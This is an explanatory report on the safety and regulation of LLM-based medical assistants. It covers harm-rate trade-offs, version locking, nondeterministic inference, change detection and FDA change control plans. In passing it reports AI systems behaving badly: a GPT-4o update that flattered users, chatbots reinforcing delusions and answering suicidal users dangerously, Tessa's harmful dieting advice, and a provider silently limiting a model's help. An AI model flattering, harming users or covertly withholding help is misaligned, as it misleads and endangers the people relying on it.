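Suppose the diabetes assistant gives a harmful answer in 1 in 5,000 conversations with free generation and 1 in 50,000 with a response library. Per 100,000 conversations, the library reduces harmful answers from 20 to 2, preventing 18. It is then worth using if the harm from one such answer is more than about 5,600 times the benefit lost in an average conversation by using the library.

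The two quantities have to be in the same unit, such as money, days of good health or anything else the team can defend. A function's position on the grid is a rough guide to *L*. Severe consequences raise *L*, and a professional who might catch the error lowers it. *B* includes both unanswered questions and correct answers that are less useful than a tailored reply would have been.

### People who get no answer

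A patient whom the assistant turns away still has her question, and she may put it to a general chatbot. Suppose the library leaves 25% of questions unanswered, 40% of those users go to such a chatbot, and it gives a harmful answer 1 time in 2,000. The added harm is

0.25 × 0.40 × 1/2,000 = 5 in 100,000

With the constraint, the total is therefore 7 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations, not 2, which is 13 fewer than without it. The constraint is worthwhile only if the harm from one such answer is more than about 7,700 times the benefit lost per conversation.

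At 50,000 conversations a month, free generation would produce 10 harmful answers. The library would produce one, but its refusals would lead to another two or three in other companies' products. The developer's own monitoring would therefore show a 90% reduction in harmful answers, while the reduction across all patients would be about 65%.

Suppose an unanswered question costs the patient $4 in time and worry, and nothing else. Since a quarter of questions go unanswered, *B* is $1, and the average harmful answer has to cost more than $7,700. But the harm rate counts every answer that *could* injure someone, and many won't because the patient notices the mistake or ignores the advice. If one in ten leads to an injury, the average injury has to cost more than $77,000. An hour of shakiness treated with a glass of juice costs far less than that and a fatal car crash costs far more, so the result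 depends on how often a bad dose leads to each.

The 40% and the 1 in 2,000 are both guesses. Speakers at a November 2025 FDA advisory committee meeting testified that people already turn to general chatbots for psychological support, often because they cannot get care (*Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, FDA, 2025). Their testimony is evidence that substitution happens, but it doesn't support any particular rate. A developer could get better figures by asking users a day after the fallback what they did next. Clinicians could also send a sample of the unanswered questions to popular chatbots and grade the replies.

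### Which inputs change the verdict

The next table changes one input at a time. The harm columns show the number of harmful answers per 100,000 conversations. The last column shows how large the harm from one such answer must be, as a multiple of *B*, for the constraint to be worthwhile.

| Change | Free generation | Constrained total | Break-even *L*/*B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 7 | 7,700 |
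| Nobody turns to a chatbot | 20 | 2 | 5,600 |
| Everyone without an answer turns to a chatbot | 20 | 14.5 | 18,200 |
| Half of all questions go unanswered | 20 | 12 | 12,500 |
| The library's harm rate doubles to 1 in 25,000 | 20 | 9 | 9,100 |
| The chatbot's harm rate is 1 in 500 | 20 | 22 | Never pays |
| Free generation's harm rate is 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 7 | 33,300 |
| Free generation's harm rate is 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 7 | Never pays |

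Whether the constraint is worthwhile depends most on the harm rate of free generation. If that rate falls below 7 in 100,000, which is less than a threefold improvement, the library causes more harm than it prevents, however severe a harmful answer is. The chatbot's harm rate would have to get 3.6 times worse to have the same effect. The share of users who turn to a chatbot cannot reverse the result by itself, even at 100%. A developer with a limited testing budget should therefore spend most of it on the free-generating version, even if it does not intend to release that version.

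Deciding separately for each function changes the answer more than most of these inputs do, because a constraint that looks doubtful for the whole assistant can be clearly worthwhile for one function. Suppose that all harmful answers, from either system, concern dosing, and that dosing accounts for a tenth of conversations. If the developer constrains only those conversations, total harm still falls from 20 to 7. But users lose only a tenth as much benefit as they would if the whole assistant were constrained, assuming the loss is spread evenly across conversations. The constraint is then justified if the harm from one harmful answer is at least about 770 times the original *B*.

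### Caution, withheld help and better models

The argument for caution begins with the fact that nobody knows the harm rates exactly. Suppose a team thinks there is a 90% chance that free generation harms 1 user in 20,000 and a 10% chance that it harms 1 in 500, because the tests may have missed something. Going by the likelier figure, the team would reject the library, since 5 in 100,000 is less than 7. But the expected rate is

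0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 24.5 in 100,000

which is more than three times the constrained total. If the pessimistic figure turned out to be true, the assistant would give 100 harmful answers in its first month. The developer can relax a constraint later but cannot undo a death, so it is reasonable to start with the constraint while the rates are this uncertain.

This argument is reasonable, but it applies to every rate in the calculation. The chatbot that the refused patients turn to may also be much worse than it looks. A team that uses a pessimistic figure for free generation and optimistic ones for everything else will choose the library whatever the evidence. The team also can't learn from operating a library how free generation would have performed, unless it generates replies that patients never see and has clinicians grade them.

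Critics of constraints argue that withholding help also harms people. In the example, 15% of all users get no answer and do not go to a chatbot. Some of them call the clinic, but others guess. If guessing and waiting injure 1 in 1,000 of this group, that adds 15 injuries per 100,000 users, and the constrained design's total rises to 22 per 100,000, above free generation's 20. The developer should count these injuries in the harm rate or in *B*, but not in both. Critics could make this argument in answering FDA's question about comparing a device with the care a patient would otherwise get.

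A better fallback can reduce this harm. If a nurse takes the unanswered questions, few patients will need to guess or look elsewhere. The cost of the constraint then includes paying the nurse, and a developer who cannot pay for one should not count on that reduction in harm when deciding whether to constrain a function.

Third, a constraint can stop being worthwhile as models improve, even if it remains safer than free generation. The free-generation harm rate that justified it last year may be wrong this year, and patients lose more benefit when an approved answer replaces a very good generated one. Both changes raise the break-even point. Better general chatbots help the library, because its refusals then do less damage. If all three harm rates fell to a quarter of their original values, the library would still prevent 65% of the harm, but to break even, the harm from a harmful answer would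 have to be about 31,000 times *B*.

A better model is not enough reason to drop a constraint, because a model can become more capable on average and still give the same bad advice about a double dose. The developer can find out only by testing. It can also write down in advance the harm rate at which it would remove the constraint, so that the decision does not depend on how impressed the team is with the new model.

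### The advisory committee's AI therapist

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee faced a decision of this kind, without numbers, on 6 November 2025. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical case. A patient with major depressive disorder has bouts of tearfulness as life gets more stressful. The patient has consistently refused therapy but is willing to try software. A doctor prescribes a device that uses a language model to generate its own replies and imitate a conversation with a human therapist. The patient, who must be at least 22 and not in therapy, uses it alone at home.

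The committee saw benefits, including earlier access to therapy, especially in rural and under-resourced areas. It also saw serious risks, such as missed signs of self-harm, invented advice and dependence on the device. Its recommendations mostly concern the conditions of use, and it did not call for a response library. A clinician should examine the patient first, partly to rule out other causes such as substance use or a metabolic condition, and should agree on a plan in case symptoms get worse. The developer could add a one-tap button that connects the patient to more help.

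FDA then asked about three ways of expanding the device's use:

| Proposed expansion | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| Sale without a prescription to people with diagnosed depression | Conceivable only for mild cases, with evidence equivalent to that for supervised use and a reliable way to verify the diagnosis |
| Diagnosis and treatment of depression without any clinician | Substantially riskier, because current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity or detect suicidality |
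| The same for several conditions related to sadness | The riskiest of the three, with a very high bar for evidence |

The committee's answers fit FDA's grid well, although the committee met nine months before FDA published it. Each expansion removes a clinician or adds undiagnosed patients, which moves the device towards greater autonomy, more severe potential harm, or both. Members were even more cautious about users aged 21 or younger.

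The rule also helps explain why the members could accept the prescription device in principle. This patient has turned down therapy and would probably get no treatment without the software, so *B* is large. Selling it without a prescription would reach even more people who have no care, but it would remove the examination that keeps the most vulnerable patients out. That would raise the harm rate by an amount nobody could estimate.

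Others at the meeting disagreed about how far to go. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminding users they are talking to software does not stop them from trusting it too much, and that regulators may need to limit what such systems can do. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, said developers must constrain these chatbots or supervise them closely. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research opposed selling devices for major depression without a prescription. She said people with mild problems can quickly reach a crisis, and patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed a warning label. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen added that companies might use FDA's authorisation to defend themselves against people their products had harmed.

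Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, warned against rigid rules that tie a device to one diagnosis or require a prescription, because so many people already use unregulated language models. He compared AI therapists to self-driving cars, which people judge against human drivers rather than perfection. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness app Ash, argued that well-designed wellness products carry little risk and should not face overly prescriptive new rules. Both have an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't affect the argument that people who can't use these products will turn to unregulated chatbots instead. Two other speakers, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, presented evidence that general chatbots reinforce delusions and give dangerous replies to people considering suicide. They wanted stronger oversight of those chatbots, but a purpose-built device also does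 more harm by turning people away when the alternative is more dangerous.

Excluding high-risk users has the same drawback. Limbic's AI therapist, which FDA admitted to its pilot programme, does not accept people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and licensed clinicians supervise everyone it accepts. Innolitics would place it on the grid under supervised action with limited consequences, but suggests that the consequences might be moderate without the exclusions. The exclusions make the device safer for its users but do not help the people it turns away, some of whom will open a general chatbot instead.

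The committee wanted trials to use stronger comparison groups than a waiting list. The patient in FDA's scenario has already refused a human therapist, so the most informative comparison group would be people who are offered no device and can do whatever they otherwise would, including talking to a general chatbot.

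## Locking a model version and what still changes

The harm rates used to justify constraining a function apply only while the system version stays fixed, and the language model is only one part of that version.

### The parts of a version

A change in any of the parts below could make the diabetes assistant answer the same message differently. The last column shows whether each part stays fixed when the developer rents a model under a dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07.

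| Part | Example of a change | Does a dated name fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the model's learned parameters | The provider trains the model further | Yes, if the provider keeps its word |
| System prompt, the standing instructions | Someone adds "be brief" | No, but the developer controls its own prompt |
| Retrieval sources, the documents that the software looks up | A clinic rewrites its leaflet on fasting | No |
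| Filters on messages and replies | The provider starts blocking questions about overdoses | No |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature, and the effort the model spends on reasoning | The provider changes a default | No, so the developer should set every value explicitly |
| Tools, the other programs that the model can use | A glucose meter starts reporting in different units | No |
| Serving software and hardware | The provider moves the model to other chips | No |

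The developer locks the parts it controls by writing out every setting, storing copies of the documents instead of links, and releasing everything under one version number. It can also record a hash of each file, a short string computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. The software checks the files against the recorded hashes whenever it starts and does not run if one fails to match.

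Providers also offer undated names, or aliases, which they can point to a newer model at any time. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, but the model's name stayed the same. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer whose dated version was about to shut down asked whether it was safe to switch to the alias. Switching may keep a product running, but the model version is no longer locked.

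A dated name is a promise about the model, and customers have few ways to check it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that developers, researchers and regulators all rely on such names, although providers may change their software and hardware or modify the model to resist new attacks. (An API, or application programming interface, is the connection through which the developer's software uses the provider's model.)

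A provider may also treat some requests differently under the same model name. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which says that Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier models, for instance by modifying the prompt, without telling the user. Anthropic put the share of affected developers at 0.03%, and the developer of a diabetes assistant is unlikely to be among them. Still, developers cannot lock this kind of change because they cannot see it.

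### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the same weights still often give different replies to the same prompt because of how computers round numbers.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does billions of such additions for each token.

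The order can vary from one request to the next for the following reason:

1. To save time, the provider's server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment.
2. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes.
3. The different rounding slightly shifts the model's token probabilities.
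4. Usually the same token still comes first. But if "16" has a probability of 0.4001 and "18" has 0.4000, a tiny shift can swap them.
5. From there, the rest of the reply may differ too.

The patient's answer can thus depend on how busy the server was. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason the same question can get different answers. Engineers had commonly blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, while the batch a request lands in varies. Other kinds of chip have the same problem, according to a passage from the company's post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

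The company sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, according to a forum summary of the company's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Servers often store their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it. This changes how many tokens the model processes at once, and so how the kernels split their sums. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this can change a reply even when the server handles requests one at a time instead of in batches. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points, more than many model upgrades do.

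A response library limits the effect of this variation but does not eliminate it. If a message scores very close to the 0.75 threshold, the patient may get the approved answer one time and the fallback another time.

### What repeatable replies cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they give up some of the shortcuts that make large batches efficient. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5% for the original version and about 34% for a later one in the serving program SGLang. SGLang's developers measured the 34% figure with the reuse of stored work switched off, so the slowdown may differ for products with long system prompts, which benefit most from reuse.

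Making one user's replies repeatable can also slow the server for other users. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single request that needed a repeatable reply forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates text the fast way, verifies it and redoes any part that fails, so the slowdown depends on how many requests need repeatable replies. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication was up to 36 times slower than the standard kind. Its method keeps most of the fast kernels and pads batches to a constant shape.

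Slower kernels are a serious problem for a provider with millions of customers but not for the diabetes assistant, which handles 50,000 conversations a month, or about 70 an hour. At that volume, a developer running its own machine could accept a large slowdown.

In return, an engineer can exactly replay the conversation a patient complained about. Comparing versions is also easier without chance differences. If 1% of answers flipped by chance, a test of 2,000 messages would show about 20 changes even if the system hadn't changed.

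*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference, arguing that variation in a model's replies is valuable. Variation is useful in testing because a single repeatable reply can hide that the model gave a dangerous alternative nearly the same probability. A team can sample many replies to each message during testing and still give patients repeatable ones. But repeatability is not evidence of safety, since a system can give the same wrong dose every time.

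### Two declines in quality without a new model

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file with the same software, and that Anthropic saw no place "where drift could happen" (Willison, 2024). Events the following year showed that much can still go wrong in the systems around an unchanged file.

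In August and early September 2025, Claude's users again reported worse replies, and this time Anthropic found three faults in its serving systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A misconfiguration corrupted the output of three models for four to nine days. The third fault, in software that translates code for Google's chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, so requests to the same model can run on different hardware.

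Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading the conversations they needed to find the bugs, according to passages Willison quotes. A medical developer should keep its own records, with patients' consent, because the provider may be unable to investigate without them.

A second case, in spring 2026, concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline of several weeks to three changes:

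| Introduced | Change | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort reduced from high to medium, to shorten waits | 7 April |
| 26 March | Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug made this repeat on every later turn | 10 April |
| 16 April | New system prompt with limits on the length of replies | 20 April |

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests. The new prompt had passed weeks of internal testing, but one test showed a 3% drop when Anthropic later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. The company at first implied that users were largely to blame, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026).

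The API was unaffected, so a developer that used the model directly, with its own prompt and settings, would have avoided all three problems, unlike one that built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a ready-made kit for agents. A team that wants a locked version should use as little of the vendor's software around the model as it can.

Providers' announcements also give poor warning of problems. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's status page listed *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, but the first notice didn't specify whether the model's replies were slow, missing or wrong.

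### Tessa

A supplier can also change the design. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, was rule-based, so users were supposed to receive only text written by researchers under Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft at Washington University in St. Louis. In the team's randomised trial of 700 women at high risk, those who used Tessa became less preoccupied with weight and shape than those on a waiting list. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) then offered Tessa to the public on software run by the company Cass.

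In spring 2023, NEDA announced that it would close its helpline, whose staff had recently voted to unionise, while it continued to promote Tessa. In late May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot. It told her she could safely lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she needed. Doctors give many dieters the same advice, but restricting food is a core symptom of several eating disorders, and this advice can make them worse. Maxwell posted her account online, and NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May.

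The researchers had not written those replies. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a 2022 upgrade had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature, and that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it.

Neither the researchers nor NEDA had a way to notice the change, which matters more than the dispute over the contract. The trial had tested a product that was no longer in service, and the new feature may have been live for months before Maxwell found it.

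For a scripted product, a few lines of code can compare every outgoing message with the approved list and block anything that isn't on it. This check would have blocked Tessa's first generated sentence. The check has to run outside the supplier's software, though, or the next upgrade may remove it.

### Detecting a silent change

A freely generating system has no approved list to compare with, so the developer has to look for changes statistically. An early study shows how easy the results are to misread. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of generated programs that ran directly fell from over half to 10%.

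The study is good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed but weak evidence that it lost ability, though many readers concluded that it had become less intelligent. Much of the fall in working programs came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, and critics found that the code itself was often fine. The marks would still have broken the product of a customer who passed the output straight to another program.

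The basic tool is a probe set, a fixed list of messages that the developer sends to the model on a schedule. Because replies vary by chance, the developer first has to learn how much they vary when the model hasn't changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a hypothesis test of whether the model's parameters have changed. A good test raises few false alarms, misses few changes and costs little to run.

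*You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of the replies with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Take the length of replies. For every length, the developer computes the share of replies that are no longer than that, once for the old sample and once for the new. The test statistic *D* is the largest gap between the two shares. If nothing has changed and each sample has *n* replies, *D* has about a 5% chance of exceeding

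1.36 × √(2/*n*)

With 500 replies in each sample, the limit is 0.086. Suppose 40% of last month's replies had at most 50 words and 55% of today's do. The gap is at least 0.15, which is above the limit, so the test detects a change. A developer who runs the test every night at the 5% level would get about 18 false alarms a year. Raising the limit to 0.123 cuts the chance of a false alarm to 0.1% per night, or about one every three years.

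Token probabilities can reveal changes to a model that don't show in its text. The model may begin its reply with "Take" on both Monday and Tuesday, even though the probability of that word has fallen from 0.62 to 0.55. *Log Probability Tracking* can use these probabilities to detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the endpoints it could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them on request.

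A statistical alarm shows only that the replies have changed. They may have become shorter and better, so the developer has to repeat the medical tests after an alarm to check for harm. The probes can also miss a problem. The Claude Code bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a probe set of single messages would have missed it. The diabetes assistant's probes should therefore include long conversations and conversations resumed the next morning, sent through the same route as real messages.

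### The costs of keeping a version

Locking a model version also preserves its faults. Suppose the assistant fails to recognise a description of low blood sugar in one conversation in 2,000, or 25 conversations a month. If a fix takes two months to write, test and approve, about 50 patients will get a wrong answer after the team has learned of the problem. The developer should therefore be able to switch a function off immediately and send its users to the fallback, which is usually safer than a hurried repair.

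Medical knowledge also goes out of date. A model's training data won't include an insulin that reached the market after training ended, or a recall from last week. The developer can keep such facts in documents that the model looks up, and update them without changing the weights. But then one of the parts in the table is no longer locked, so a clinician has to review each new document and someone has to test how the model uses it.

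Users also change, sometimes for a month, as during Ramadan, and sometimes for longer, as when a clinic starts enrolling pregnant patients. Attackers adapt faster, and once someone finds a message that gets a model to ignore its instructions, that message can work on every copy of that version until the developer changes something.

### Retirement by the provider

A rented version also has an end date. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations* page. An earlier version of the page gave six months as the general rule. Anthropic has announced the retirement of most models about a year after release. Microsoft's terms for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, as copied in *Model retirements*, are similar. OpenAI's own terms vary by model type, according to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*.

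| Provider | Lifetime | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usually about a year before deprecation | 60 days |
| Microsoft Azure, generally available models | At least 365 days from launch | 60 days |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | Varies | 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | Varies | As little as 2 weeks |

OpenAI may give even less notice if safety or compliance requires it. Its GPT-5 version dated 7 August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. On Anthropic's service, requests to a retired model fail, and the company warns that deprecated models are likely to be less reliable even before retirement. Retirement dates may differ for customers who use Claude through another company's cloud.

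Sixty days is very short for a medical product. Grading 30,000 conversations takes about 5,000 hours, so fifteen clinicians would have to work full-time to finish in time. If the replacement needed a new FDA review as long as UpDoc's 85 days, the old model would be gone before the new one was authorised. A response library speeds up the grading but doesn't shorten the review. The developer should start work on a successor well before any notice arrives, or negotiate a longer term in its contract.

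The alternative is to run a model with open weights, which anyone can download. The developer keeps its own copy, checks the hash and can use the model for as long as it has suitable hardware. It also controls the batches and kernels and can see every token probability, which makes it much easier to get repeatable replies and detect changes. But it has to pay for the machines, protect them from intruders and keep people on call. Security updates to the serving software, or a new type of chip, can still change the arithmetic. Many of the most capable models are also not available for download.

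For a narrow task such as extracting a glucose reading, an open model is probably the better choice, because the developer can test it thoroughly and has little use for a frontier model's wider abilities. The case for renting a frontier model is stronger for open-ended explanation. The manufacturer is responsible for the result either way. FDA noted in 2024 that a manufacturer using off-the-shelf software generally gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safe performance, and that a foundation model raises a similar problem.

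### Industry's objection to static rules

Device makers worry that regulators will make these drawbacks worse. In a November letter to the FDA, the Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, argued that rules built for physical devices can force generative AI into "static, deterministic molds". It said this would undermine gradual improvement, rapid safety updates and the ability to adapt to context. If every update requires heavy paperwork or a new submission, manufacturers may delay even safe and essential ones.

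The point about safety updates is good, as the 50 patients above illustrate. The complaint about context is weaker, because a model with fixed weights still adapts its replies to each conversation. The association also does not say how many updates manufacturers have delayed. Small updates are not reliably safe, as shown by Anthropic's limits on reply length, which looked like a minor edit and passed weeks of testing.

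The letter raises a harder problem with changes made by hospitals, which often adapt a product's prompts, templates and reference documents to their own needs. It is unclear when the device's authorisation still covers such changes, and when they amount to a new design or even make the hospital a manufacturer. If a developer locks its own version but lets 40 hospitals edit the prompt, 40 versions may be in use when the developer has tested only one.

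The association suggests looking at how the US regulates clinical laboratories, which may adjust their methods within written procedures as long as they pass regular proficiency tests. It also praises the FDA's use of predetermined change control plans for predictive AI, and asks the FDA to find out whether manufacturers can define the scope of such a plan for a generative product.

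## Writing a predetermined change control plan

Suppose the diabetes assistant's developer finds a better way to recognise descriptions of low blood sugar. In the US, a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission, and the developer must wait for FDA's decision before releasing the change. FDA took 85 days to review UpDoc. Reviewing six improvements one after another at that pace would take 510 days, so the developer would probably save them up for one large release and drop the smaller improvements.

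The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the problem to a system that evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make and the tests each must pass, and FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

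The journal article *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues for such plans by citing AI models that change as they encounter new data. But MedTech Dive noted that the devices on the market in 2024 were still locked, so in practice a plan mostly helps a manufacturer that retrains its model and releases the result as a new version.

### From the 2019 proposal to the current guidance

FDA introduced the idea in its 2019 discussion paper, and in February 2020 it authorised heart ultrasound software from Caption Health with a plan for future changes. Congress gave such plans a clear legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the US device statute. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of FDA's guidance, explains that a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new 510(k) notification or supplement to a premarket approval. FDA may attach conditions, such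 as performance requirements or a duty to notify users if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

FDA issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024, following an April 2023 draft. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found little difference from the draft except that the title now covered all AI-enabled software, not just machine learning. The final text also added a section on tracking a plan's versions. A separate draft from August 2024 applies the same idea to devices without AI, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. FDA made finalising that draft a priority for 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

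FDA reissued the AI guidance on 18 August 2025, apparently without changing the framework. FDA's web page for the new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lists no changes and describes the same three-part plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes the August text and also covers familiar material, including the flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission. The reissue still caused some confusion. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) calls the December 2024 document "initial guidance", although FDA had already presented it as final in a webinar.

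The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the statute.

### Describing the changes

A plan begins with the description of modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. "Retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within two percentage points of the original" could qualify, unlike "improve the model", because a test can measure sensitivity, the share of real cases that the device catches.

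For each change, the manufacturer states its reasons, how often it expects to make the change, and whether people or software will carry it out. FDA will consider plans that let software update itself, but suggests setting clear boundaries for those updates. The manufacturer also has to say whether every site will get the same version. If a hospital will get its own version, the plan should describe the local conditions that justify this.

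FDA considers three kinds of change potentially suitable:

- better measured performance, for instance after retraining on new data of the same type
- new or altered inputs, such as images from another make of scanner or the patient's age
- limited changes in use, such as better support for a subgroup of the patients whom the device already serves

Every change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA thinks it would struggle to judge most changes to a device's indications (the conditions and patients it is for) in advance.

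Planned changes are harder to specify for generative products. In *FDA Perspective*, a set of slides for the November 2025 advisory committee meeting, Guerrieri (2025) asked how specific the planned changes can be "given the nature of the technology". Even for a prompt edit, a developer can write down the exact words it will add, such as "be brief", and still not know how they will affect the replies. The description therefore has to set limits on the assistant's behaviour after the edit, and the tests have to check those limits.

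### The modification protocol

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. FDA divides it into four components.

Data management covers where new data will come from and how the manufacturer will keep training data apart from test data. Model developers should have no access to the test set. The plan should also explain how experts will decide the reference standard, FDA's term for the right answer in each case. FDA also asks how the manufacturer will avoid bias if it uses one test set for several updates.

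In the retraining component of the plan, the manufacturer identifies the parts of the software that may change, the events that trigger retraining, and the reasons for any change to the model's architecture. A developer that rents its model can't complete this component in the usual way because the supplier does the training. The developer can describe the parts it controls, such as prompts and thresholds, and the circumstances in which it would move to a newer model.

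The performance evaluation contains the pass marks and statistical tests, which the manufacturer fixes in advance. FDA wants each update compared with both the last version and the original. If an emergency detector were compared only with its last version, and each update could be two percentage points less sensitive, five updates could lower its sensitivity from 95% to 85% without failing a test. A comparison with the original would catch the decline.

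If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a damaged data file. This exception is sensible, but someone outside the development team should approve each repeat, to keep the team from retesting until the change passes.

Update procedures cover how the new version reaches users, what they are told about it, and how the manufacturer will monitor the device afterwards. FDA also asks whether there will be criteria for going back to the previous version. The labelling should say that the device has an authorised plan but describe only the version in use, because listing unreleased improvements could mislead users.

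Finally, a table should link each planned change to its methods for data, retraining, evaluation and release, so a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test.

### The impact assessment

The impact assessment explains why the benefits of the planned changes outweigh their risks. FDA asks the manufacturer to:

1. compare the device with each change made on its own to the device with none of them
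2. discuss the benefits and risks of each change, including bias
3. explain how the planned tests will keep the device safe and effective
4. consider how making one change affects another
5. describe the cumulative effect of making them all

Combinations of changes quickly become too numerous to test. With three optional changes, there are 2^3 = 8 possible versions of the device, including the original. With ten, there are 1,024. A manufacturer that tests each of the ten changes alone and then all ten together leaves 1,012 of the 1,023 new versions untested. This is a good reason for FDA's advice to keep the list short. A manufacturer can also fix the order of the changes and test each new version as a whole before making the next one.

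### Which changes need a new submission

When a manufacturer with an authorised plan wants to change its device, FDA's flowchart works roughly like this:

1. Check whether the plan's description of modifications includes the change.
2. If it does, and the manufacturer has followed the modification protocol, release the change without a new submission and document it in the quality system (the company's formal procedures for designing and making devices).
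3. If the plan includes the change but the manufacturer has departed from the protocol, expect to need a new submission.
4. If the plan does not include the change, apply the ordinary rules. A major change in intended use, or one that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, needs a new submission. The manufacturer can document lesser changes itself.

A manufacturer can leave planned changes unmade without violating its plan. But departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", according to Innolitics' transcript, and FDA can respond by seizing products or seeking an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

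When a company seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan, the statute also requires it to use the version of that device from before the planned changes. The company can use the updated version only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Without this rule, changes that FDA never examined individually could become the standard for other companies' devices.

FDA illustrates the rules with six hypothetical devices:

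| Device | Fits the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | A claim that the monitor predicts instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications | A thermal camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at some sites | The same retraining with a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
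| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Retraining that improves the detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in a group of children |
| Feeding tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
| Cancer imaging system used with a drug | Faster detection without an unacceptable loss of accuracy | A new patient population or a modified drug dose |

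The ventilator example shows how strict the protocol is. The plan covered the retraining, but the manufacturer tested the result differently from how it had promised.

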